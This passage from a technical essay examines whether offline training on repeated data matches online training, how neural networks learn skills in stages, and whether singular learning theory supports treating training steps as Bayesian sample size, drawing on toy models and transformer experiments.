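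Michaud and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by plotting the loss on each subtask for an online run and for an offline run on 5 million samples. With batches of 20,000, the offline run began its second pass after 250 steps. In both runs, the loss dropped abruptly at different times for different subtasks, but they don't report whether the two runs learned the subtasks in the same order. The offline run also learned some subtasks after its average test loss had passed its minimum, so anyone who stopped training at that minimum would have underestimated how many stages the dataset supported.

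### Simple statistics first

Several studies have examined the order in which image classifiers learn. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and later learn more complex functions. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the images a network uses at each point in training.

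Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set and tested it on real images. The crudest imitation replaced each class with random images that matched the class's average and its covariances between pixels, but had no other structure. Another came from generative networks trained on each class, and the most realistic was CIFAR-5m. As long as a network trained on an imitation did as well as a ResNet-18 trained on real images, the real images' extra structure had not yet helped.

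Training on the crudest imitation matched training on the real data for about 50 steps, the second for about 1,000 and CIFAR-5m for about 2,000. The network therefore relied on averages and covariances first and used more complicated structure later. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in other convolutional networks, a Vision Transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

These offline runs lasted 200 epochs with batches of 128. On 50,000 images, step 1,000 falls in the third pass and step 2,000 in the sixth, so the order held after images began to repeat. There was no matching online run on images. The result also points to a limit of the original deep bootstrap experiments, which used the artificial images of CIFAR-5m for both runs. If some late stages depend on details those images lack, neither run could have reached them.

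Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron to separate two classes of points, using both fresh and fixed data. With a new sample at every step, the neuron first used the difference between the class averages, then the covariances, and finally the finer structure. They then trained it on fixed sets of different sizes and recorded its best test accuracy for each. With few samples, it did no better on the real data than on an imitation that matched only its averages and covariances. It needed more samples to benefit from the finer structure.

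So the statistics that the neuron uses later in online training are also the ones that need more data, as the prediction requires. However, the experiment recorded only the best result for each dataset size and didn't follow the offline runs from stage to stage.

### Stages in two small transformers

In the most detailed study of stages, Hoogland and colleagues examined the insides of networks as well as their predictions. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that performs linear regression. The regression model receives a sequence of input-output pairs that follow one linear rule. To predict the next output, it must work out the rule from the earlier pairs without changing its parameters, which is an example of in-context learning.

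The researchers tracked the local learning coefficient to find stages without deciding in advance what to look for. This coefficient measures model complexity near a given set of parameters, and it is lower where more directions leave the loss unchanged. They estimated it at saved snapshots by running a noisy search near the current parameters and measuring how much the loss rose. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention patterns within each stage.

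| Model | Steps | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions based on the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
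| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Better predictions on typical sequences, but worse ones on unusually large inputs |

Each model also had a final stage that showed no significant change. Repeating the training from different random starting points gave similar divisions into stages.

Both models were trained online for a single epoch, the language model on 5 million text sequences and the regression model on 128 million new sequences. These runs show that stages exist, but not whether training on a fixed dataset would preserve them. With a fixed set of 100,000 text sequences, the language model would be in its ninth pass at the step where induction heads began to form in the online run. It is unknown whether they would still form, and at the same step.

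Even if the order were preserved, a repeated sample could have a different effect on each pass. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on a list of living things and their features. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was separating animals from plants, but hurt while it was separating mammals from birds. An offline run uses the same sample at all of these stages instead of only one, as an online run does.

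### When a skill is learned

A simple model gives the timing of each stage in both steps and samples. Suppose that a task consists of separate skills, that each sample needs exactly one of them, and that the $k$th most common skill is needed with probability

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive $\alpha$. Only samples that need a skill push the network towards learning it, so the average gradient for skill $k$ is proportional to $p_k$. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its gradient, an online run learns skill $k$ at

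$$t_k \propto \frac{1}{p_k} \propto k^{\alpha+1}$$

Now suppose that training can last as long as necessary but the dataset has only $n$ samples. If the network needs at least $c$ examples of a skill, it can learn skill $k$ only when $n p_k \geq c$. The smallest sufficient dataset is therefore

$$n_k = \frac{c}{p_k} \propto k^{\alpha+1}$$

Michaud and colleagues argue that loss falls with the same exponent in training steps and dataset size. After a model has learned $k$ skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it has not yet learned, which falls as $k^{-\alpha}$. Loss therefore falls as $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with the number of steps $t$ and as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with dataset size $n$.

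In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found that a two-layer network needed about 800 examples to learn a subtask of the same kind. The table uses that figure with $\alpha = 1$ and assumes the online run learns the first skill in 1,000 steps.

| Skill | Share of samples | Steps needed online | Size of fixed dataset needed |
|---|---|---|---|
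| 1st | 61% | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 2nd | 15% | 4,000 | 5,300 |
| 5th | 2.4% | 25,000 | 33,000 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 100,000 | 132,000 |

An offline run on 33,000 samples would learn the first five skills in order but no others, no matter how long it continued. The last two columns both grow as $k^2$, but they match only up to a constant factor, as in kernel regression.

Nam and colleagues also solved a version in which the learning curve for each skill has an exact formula. If $n_k$ now stands for the number of training samples that need skill $k$, the strength $R_k$ of that skill, which has a maximum of $S$, is

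$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta S (n_k/n)\, t}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For an online run, $p_k$ replaces $n_k/n$. The offline run therefore learns a skill earlier or later than the online run only if its dataset happens to contain unusually many or few examples of it.

Chance can reorder skills in this model, but only those with similar frequencies. If two neighbouring skills have about 800 examples each, the difference between their counts typically varies by about 40, or 5% of either count, from one dataset to another. With $\alpha = 1$, the 40th skill is 5% more common than the 41st, so their order would be reversed in about one dataset in six. The first skill is four times as common as the second, so those two would stay in order in any dataset of reasonable size.

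The formula assumes that the network has a built-in component for each skill and can learn the skill from a single example. Real networks have to discover the skills, which is why Nam and colleagues added the requirement of 800 examples. In their extended model, 400 examples bring a skill to 29% of full strength. Real networks changed more abruptly than this as the dataset grew, so a fixed dataset probably cuts the sequence off more sharply than the model predicts.

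### Where steps and samples come apart

Measurements support the order more strongly than the timing. In theory, the number of subtasks learned grows with the same exponent in training steps as in data. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as much of either should multiply that number by about 5.2. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the number learned from a fixed dataset roughly followed this prediction. However, the number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, so ten times as many steps would multiply the number of subtasks learned by about 7.6.

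The optimizer may account for some of the difference. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two such subtasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after learning the common one. In their simplified model, plain stochastic gradient descent takes about ten times as long to learn the rare subtask as the common one, as the theory predicts. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component takes about twice as long, however rare the second subtask is. While the common subtask has the larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, so the model learns little of the rare one until that gradient shrinks. Adam falls between these two methods. Changing the optimizer can therefore move a stage to a different training step without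 adding any examples of the rare skill.

Recent theory extends the frequency argument to ordinary classification. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier with a large number $K$ of classes, trained with the cross-entropy loss. They proved that gradient flow on the population loss learns a class with frequency $\pi_i$ at a time of about

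$$t_i \approx \frac{\log K}{\pi_i}$$

so it learns the classes from most to least common. If the frequencies follow a steep enough power law, the loss stays level until the classifier learns the most common class, falls as a power of time while it learns the others, and finally falls as $1/t$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the power in the middle period matches the skill model's. When samples within a class vary randomly, the proof covers only a limited training time, which is shorter for noisier data.

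Online stochastic gradient descent follows the same path if the learning rate is suitable, with $t$ equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. With 1,000 classes and a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, it takes about 6,900 steps to learn a class that makes up 10% of the data and about 69,000 to learn one that makes up 1%. Halving the learning rate doubles both step counts, and therefore the number of fresh samples used. So the number of samples an online run uses to reach a stage is not the minimum a network needs to learn it.

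### When the number of tasks decides which stages appear

Some stages depend on the number of distinct tasks the samples come from, rather than the number of distinct samples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers that perform linear regression in context. They fixed a set of $M$ tasks, each a linear rule, and generated new sequences from them throughout training, so only the tasks repeated.

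The transformer can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorize the $M$ tasks and identify which one produced the current sequence, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Or it can carry out ridge regression, which also works on tasks it has never encountered. After 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, the outcome depended on whether $M$ was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Training on more sequences moved the transformer towards memorization below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

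These runs are offline in the sense that they reuse a fixed set of tasks. Their online counterpart is a transformer that receives a new task with every sequence. Part of the result resembles the deep bootstrap under this comparison. In a smaller transformer trained on few tasks, predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Up to about 1,000 tasks, the step at which this reversal happened was proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the time before the offline and online runs diverged.

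A transformer trained on 4,096 tasks did not follow this pattern. It was still approaching ridge regression when training ended at 2 million steps, although by the same rule it should have turned away about twice as late as one trained on 1,024 tasks. The threshold for this smaller transformer lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the stages in a related problem. Each sequence comes from one of $K$ Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A general strategy works for any chain and predicts from either how often each state occurs in the current sequence or how often one state follows another. A memorizing strategy identifies which training chain produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds,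 $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$, that determine which strategies appear.

| Number of chains | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Below $K_1^*$ | General, from state frequencies; then memorizing |
| Between $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$ | General, from state frequencies; general, from transitions; then memorizing |
| Above $K_2^*$ | General, from state frequencies; general, from transitions |

Above $K_1^*$, the transition-based strategy appeared at the same step regardless of the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute $K_1^*$ to a race between the parts of the network that memorize and those that generalize. This partly supports the truncation prediction, because with too few chains, the network memorizes them before the next general stage can begin. They attribute $K_2^*$ to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve the chains reliably. Above $K_2^*$, the final memorizing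 stage never occurs. The number of chains therefore changes which stages occur as well as where the sequence ends.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, took transformers trained with different numbers of regression tasks and compared how their predictions on the same inputs changed during training. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the paths of these predictions bent towards ridge regression before ending at memorization, and the bend grew stronger as the number of tasks approached the threshold. Carroll and colleagues explain the bend by a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, an idea they take from Bayesian theory. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reviews similar thresholds and temporary general strategies in other in-context problems, including classification.

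With fewer than $K_1^*$ chains, extra training steps only improve the memorizing strategy. More sequences from the same chains wouldn't help either, since every sequence was already fresh. Only adding new chains would make the missing stage appear. A larger collection of ordinary text usually has both more documents and more varied tasks, so varying only the collection's size can't show which of the two a later stage depends on.

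## Does the finding justify reading training time as sample size in singular learning theory?

The deep bootstrap finding does not by itself justify treating training steps as samples in singular learning theory. That also requires evidence that training moves through parameter space roughly as Bayesian inference does when its dataset grows, and this evidence has to come from other work.

### How the posterior changes as data arrive

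Bayesian inference does not choose a single set of parameters. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, which gives every possible parameter vector a probability density before any data arrive. After $n$ samples, the prior becomes the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

Here $D_n$ is the dataset and $L_n$ is the empirical loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the samples. Parameters that fit badly lose probability exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The formula contains no optimizer, learning rate or training time.

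To compare regions of parameter space, such as two different ways of solving a task, one calculates the free energy of each region $W$:

$$F_n(W) = -\ln \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. If two regions differ by 5 in free energy, the one with the lower free energy is about 150 times as probable as the other.

A region can have low free energy because its best parameters fit very well, or because a large volume of its parameters fit almost as well as the best ones. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes this volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of parameters whose population loss is within $\epsilon$ of the region's best shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so a lower $\lambda$ means a larger volume. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave Filan a simple example in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP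 (2024). If the loss near its minimum is a sum of ten squares, $\lambda$ is 5. If two of the ten parameters have no effect, only eight squares remain and $\lambda$ is 4.

Most of a region's posterior probability comes from parameters whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, so the integral is about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and taking the negative logarithm gives

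$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \ln n + c$$

where $L$ is the loss of the region's best parameters and $c$ includes the effect of the prior. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory, proved a precise version with further terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$.

Now suppose that region B has a lower loss than region A but a higher learning coefficient. Their free energies are equal when

$$n\,(L_A - L_B) = (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n + (c_B - c_A)$$

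The left side grows in proportion to $n$ and the right side only as $\ln n$, so B eventually has the lower free energy. The critical sample size is the one at which the two sides are equal. Below it, A has more posterior probability than B, and above it B has more. This shift is a Bayesian phase transition.

A fixed dataset therefore gives a fixed posterior, however long someone trains a network on it.

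### A transition at about 600 samples

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six input features into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

In each sample, one randomly chosen feature has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The weights $W$ can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each feature. In one solution, the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In another, the 6-gon, the arrows form a hexagon and the network represents all six features. Both solutions are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero, so training can stall near them.

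The 6-gon fixes three parameters that are free in the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. Fixing each parameter adds one half to the learning coefficient.

| | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss $L$ | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant $c$ | 3.62417 | 6.37767 |

The constants come from the prior, which makes large weights less probable and so counts against the 6-gon. The condition for equal free energy is

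$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \ln n + 2.7535$$

and the solution is $n \approx 601$. Leaving out the constants would give about 445, so they matter at this scale. According to the formula, the 5-gon is about 170 times as probable as the 6-gon at 300 samples, and the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon at 1,000.

Chen and colleagues checked the prediction by sampling from the posterior. For each $n$, they generated ten datasets, drew parameters with a Markov chain method and classified them by the shape of their arrows. The posterior shifted from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 samples. The agreement with the prediction depends on how the loss is scaled, because the paper's probability model contains a factor of one half that its tabulated losses omit. Including that factor in the losses would move the prediction to about 1,300. Below about 400 samples the classification became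 unreliable, so the experiment does not test the formula well there.

### What gradient descent did in the same model

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 samples, using batches of 20 for 4,500 epochs (225,000 steps). They started the runs close to a 4-gon so that they would pass through solutions with high loss.

Only about a quarter of 30 such runs made any dynamical transition, meaning a move from one loss plateau to a lower one, but those that did moved between the critical points that Chen and colleagues had classified. One run stayed on a plateau near one type of 4-gon, then moved to another type and then to the 5-gon. At each move, the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose. In a second experiment, 400 runs that started from posterior samples also stalled at the known critical points, and those with lower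 loss had higher estimated coefficients.

None of the runs moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though this is the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may happen with a low probability per step. The posterior can shift between distant regions as data arrive, but gradient descent has to move through the parameters between them, where a barrier of high loss can stop it.

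These runs directly test whether training time can be read as sample size, and that reading fits the results poorly. If sample size means every sample processed, batches of 20 reach 601 samples after about 30 steps, and the network should soon have left the 5-gon. If it means distinct samples, the count reached 1,000 after one epoch and stayed there, although the networks kept moving between plateaus. At 1,000 samples the posterior also strongly favours the 6-gon.

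Some runs instead moved from the 5-gon to a variant, the $5^+$-gon, which always outputs the ignored feature's average value, 1/12, for that feature. The variant has a loss of 0.06180 and the same learning coefficient as the 6-gon. With the paper's constants, the formula favors the 6-gon over the variant at any sample size above about 200, and the 5-gon over the variant at sample sizes below about 1,600. The networks had only 1,000 samples, so these runs moved to a configuration that the formula ranks below the one they left.

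### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves from one region to another, a Bayesian phase transition occurs between the same two regions at some sample size. The hypothesis allows Bayesian transitions that don't appear in training, such as the one to the 6-gon.

A counterexample would be a dynamical transition for which the free energies of the two regions never cross in a way that switches the posterior from the earlier region to the later one as the sample size grows. If the later region had a lower loss, a lower learning coefficient and a lower constant, for instance, the posterior would favour it at every sample size. In the toy model, most of the observed transitions appear to have antecedents, such as the one at about 380 samples for the move from a 4-gon to the 5-gon. Two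 transitions between very degenerate 4-gons, in which some outputs are permanently switched off, are inconclusive. Their predicted critical sample sizes are so small that the constants and errors in estimating $\lambda$ could change whether an antecedent is predicted.

The theory also restricts the order of transitions. If the constants are equal, each Bayesian transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the sequences that gradient descent followed, which supports the idea that Bayesian learning and gradient descent share an order of transitions.

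Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no rule for converting steps into samples. An antecedent at 380 samples could correspond to a dynamical transition at step 1,000 or step 100,000.

### The assumptions between steps and stages

Someone who wants to use the deep bootstrap finding to read training time as sample size needs all of the following to be true:

1. An offline run after $t$ steps resembles an online run after $t$ steps.
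2. An online run's progress depends on how many samples it has used.
3. Gradient descent on $n$ samples leads to the region where the posterior for $n$ samples has most of its probability.
4. The stages that researchers observe in training correspond to transitions of that posterior.

The deep bootstrap experiments test only how closely offline runs resemble online runs. Nakkiran and colleagues describe their result as a connection between generalization and online learning, and they trained the networks in both settings with an optimizer. They did not choose a prior or sample from a posterior, and their results would be the same whether or not gradient descent behaves like Bayesian inference.

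Kernel regression shows that a match between the fixed-dataset run and the fresh-data run does not imply Bayesian phase transitions. Its two runs agree for long periods and learning happens in stages, but the model is linear in its parameters. Its squared loss is therefore convex, and there are no competing solutions for the posterior to shift between.

The singular learning theory literature also does not appear to use the finding. Chen and colleagues do not cite it, and a limited search found no paper on the theory that does. Readers might infer that the finding supports the theory, but that inference needs its own argument.

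### From repeated steps to fresh samples

Offline and online steps match best in well-labelled image classification, and even there the match is in soft-error. Free energy depends on log loss, the measure on which the two image classifiers differed most.

Online training at a fixed batch size uses the same number of new samples at every step, so counting steps is equivalent to counting samples. Simple models of skill learning also support equating the two. The main objection is that the learning rate affects a network trained for one pass over 10,000 samples but has no effect on the posterior for those samples.

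One could also try to build repetition directly into the posterior by treating each pass as new evidence. After $K$ passes over $n$ samples, the weight of a parameter would be $e^{-KnL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, and the free energy of a region would be roughly

$$KnL_n + \lambda \ln(Kn) + c$$

This is the formula for $Kn$ fresh samples, except that it uses the loss on the $n$ available samples. In the toy model, three passes over 200 samples would be worth about 600 samples if the two polygons differed in loss by about as much on those 200 samples as on the whole distribution. With more passes, chance differences between the empirical and population loss matter more, because repetition multiplies them instead of averaging them out.

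That would be only a Bayesian analogy for the deep bootstrap and its eventual failure. Counting the same evidence twice violates Bayes' rule, and the deep bootstrap experiments give no reason to think that gradient descent follows this distribution.

### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Kernel regression is the clearest positive example. With noiseless labels, an offline run that starts from zero and trains to completion makes the same predictions as the average over a posterior whose Gaussian prior comes from the same kernel. Together with the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues, this means that training time and sample size correspond in kernel regression, though only as powers of the input dimension. The posterior average learns in steps because more data determine more directions within one bowl of the loss, not because the posterior jumps between regions.

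Deep linear networks are closer to the case the theory is meant for, because different regions of their parameter space have different learning coefficients. When they start with small weights, they tend to learn a simple approximation to the target first and then add complexity one rank at a time. Murfet told Filan that the Bayesian account of moving through parameter space describes exactly what happens in these networks. But the theory of their training is only partly rigorous, and Murfet called it a big leap to assume that the same holds for neural networks in general.

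Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, study where gradient descent ends up after very long training. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the learning coefficient describes the shape of the spaces and another quantity describes how easily the network moves through them. If the run settles into a local steady state, the probability of finding it at $w$ is

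$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-\gamma L_m(w)/D}$$

where $m$ is the fixed number of training samples, $\gamma$ is a constant and $D$ describes the speed of diffusion. With $\gamma = 1$, raising this distribution to the power $mD$ gives the ordinary likelihood, $e^{-mL_m(w)}$. The steady state is therefore a tempered version of the posterior, meaning that it gives the same evidence a different strength.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks on a small artificial dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often gradient descent and an approximate posterior sampler reached each cluster. Gradient descent favoured one cluster more than the sampler did. After the correction for tempering, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean they were identical). The correction depends on a length scale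 that they chose by checking which values fitted the solutions best, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the prediction were untuned. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

This is evidence that gradient descent can resemble Bayesian inference late in training, but it doesn't support treating training time as sample size. In a steady state, the distribution stops changing as training continues. The sample size in the formula is $m$, the size of the dataset, which doesn't increase with more training steps.

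### Training time as evidence in transformers

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* contains the most detailed attempt to turn training steps into Bayesian evidence. Its simplest task uses a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. A transformer receives a sequence of balls from one urn and predicts the next one. It can memorize the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mixture from the balls so far, which also works for new urns. The paper's linear regression and classification tasks offer a similar choice.

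The researchers model the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorizing strategy $M$ and the generalizing strategy $G$. The weights are posterior probabilities, and the log of their ratio after $N$ training steps is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)\ln 2$$

$L$ is a strategy's average loss, and $K$ is its complexity, estimated by compressing a program for the strategy together with any data it needs. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the simpler general strategy has more weight. If memorizing gives a lower loss, the evidence for it grows until it outweighs the general strategy.

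This has nearly the same form as the comparison of free energies, but with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ in place of $n$. To derive this, the researchers assume that the network's loss approaches its final value as $N^{-\alpha}$. They add up the excess loss over all $N$ steps and divide the total by the amount an ideal Bayesian learner would remove in one update. The sum grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so later steps add less evidence than earlier ones. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many steps.

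The model predicts the transformers' outputs very well with only three fitted numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. These were fitted to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the rest were kept for testing. In linear regression, the model explained 97% of the variation in predictions on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

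This is the strongest case for treating training time as a form of evidence, but it also counts against equating steps with samples, because the conversion from steps to samples is sublinear. The exponent has to be fitted to the network's behaviour in each setting, since nobody can yet calculate it from the batch size and learning rate alone.

The experiments also don't test the reuse of samples, which is what the deep bootstrap is about. They were online runs, with new sequences generated at every step, although the underlying tasks repeated. The batch size was fixed within each setting, so the results can't separate the effect of steps from that of samples. The posterior covers two strategies rather than all the network's parameters, and the model doesn't apply at the very start of training, before either strategy describes the network. In two of the longest runs, of 2 million and 10 million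 steps, the transformers moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

Carroll and colleagues use the free energy formula itself, but only to predict qualitatively when a transformer should use ridge regression and when it should memorize its training tasks. With few tasks, memorizing should have a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient than ridge regression, so the network should learn to memorize directly. With an intermediate number, memorizing should still have a lower loss but a higher coefficient, so the network should approach ridge regression first and memorize later. With many tasks, memorizing lowers the loss so little that the network should stay near ridge regression for a very long time.

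The trained transformers followed this pattern. The estimated learning coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge regression temporarily. With more than 32 tasks, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those networks had not fully memorized the tasks.

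The experiments don't match the theory when there are many tasks. As long as memorizing lowers the loss at all, the term $nL$ must eventually outweigh the complexity term. Yet transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression until training ended. Carroll and colleagues list too little training, limited network capacity and a loss of the ability to keep learning as possible reasons. Alternatively, training and Bayesian inference may differ here. The urn experiments give some support to too little training as the explanation, because transformers trained on many urns continued to drift slowly towards memorization.

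### Are observed stages posterior transitions?

Several predictions from the Bayesian account have succeeded. Lee and colleagues considered transitions, during which the posterior divides its probability between two regions. The effect of one training sample on the loss of another then has an extra term proportional to the product of the two regions' probabilities. That product is largest when each probability is one half, so the influence between samples should peak during a transition. The influence can also change sign.

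Lee and colleagues found such peaks and sign changes in a small network that learned a hierarchy of living things. When they retrained the network and left out a particular sample for a short period, the loss changed most if that period coincided with the predicted peak. This is good evidence that the Bayesian description can identify important moments in training. It doesn't show that those moments occur at particular sample sizes, because they estimated a posterior around each saved snapshot, and the optimizer had already determined where each snapshot was.

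Measurements of the learning coefficient have the same limitation, because they describe the loss landscape around the network's current parameters. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues used the same 1,000 samples for every measurement in a run, so a rise in the coefficient came from a change in the parameters, not in $n$.

Rising complexity is also weak evidence for a specifically Bayesian process. Deep linear networks learn simple approximations first, and gradient descent alone can explain this. Networks that learn common skills before rare ones also go through stages, and no posterior is needed to explain them. To favour the Bayesian account, an experiment has to test something that these explanations do not predict equally well, such as which of two solutions with different learning coefficients a network will approach first.

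Some stages don't fit the simplest version of the theory. In the transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the estimated learning coefficient fell during some periods, whereas the basic trade-off predicts that it rises when loss falls. Grokking raises a similar problem if a network moves from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler one with equally low loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that the smaller terms in the free energy formula could allow such transitions. Researchers understand those terms much less well than $nL$ and $\lambda \ln n$, so relying on them makes the theory harder to test.

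It is also unclear how far the idea of separate stages applies to large models. Murfet suggested to Filan that a large network learns many things at once, so one part could go through a transition while another steadily memorizes facts, such as the names of US presidents. The overall loss would then show no plateau. Studying parts of the network separately might reveal these local transitions, but this explanation makes a smooth loss curve weaker evidence against the theory.

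### How researchers describe the connection

Researchers who use singular learning theory to study training generally present the connection between training time and sample size as a working assumption. Murfet said in 2024 that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification, and that "the relation between N and training is unclear". In 2025, Carroll and colleagues attributed the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle" of model selection during training, in which loss and the learning coefficient are central.

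Most recently, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replaced loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. They proved that the learning coefficient of the regret governs how a generalized posterior over the agent's behaviour concentrates as the agent gains experience.

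They then trained an agent with gradient descent to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head reliably for the top-left area, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated learning coefficient rose, as in the toy model with polygons.

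The theorem applies to the posterior, and the experiment tests whether gradient descent behaves similarly. Elliott and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as a partial model of training and write that its transitions are "conjecturally related" to the stages of gradient descent in supervised learning. They still described it this way in November 2026, after several successful qualitative predictions.
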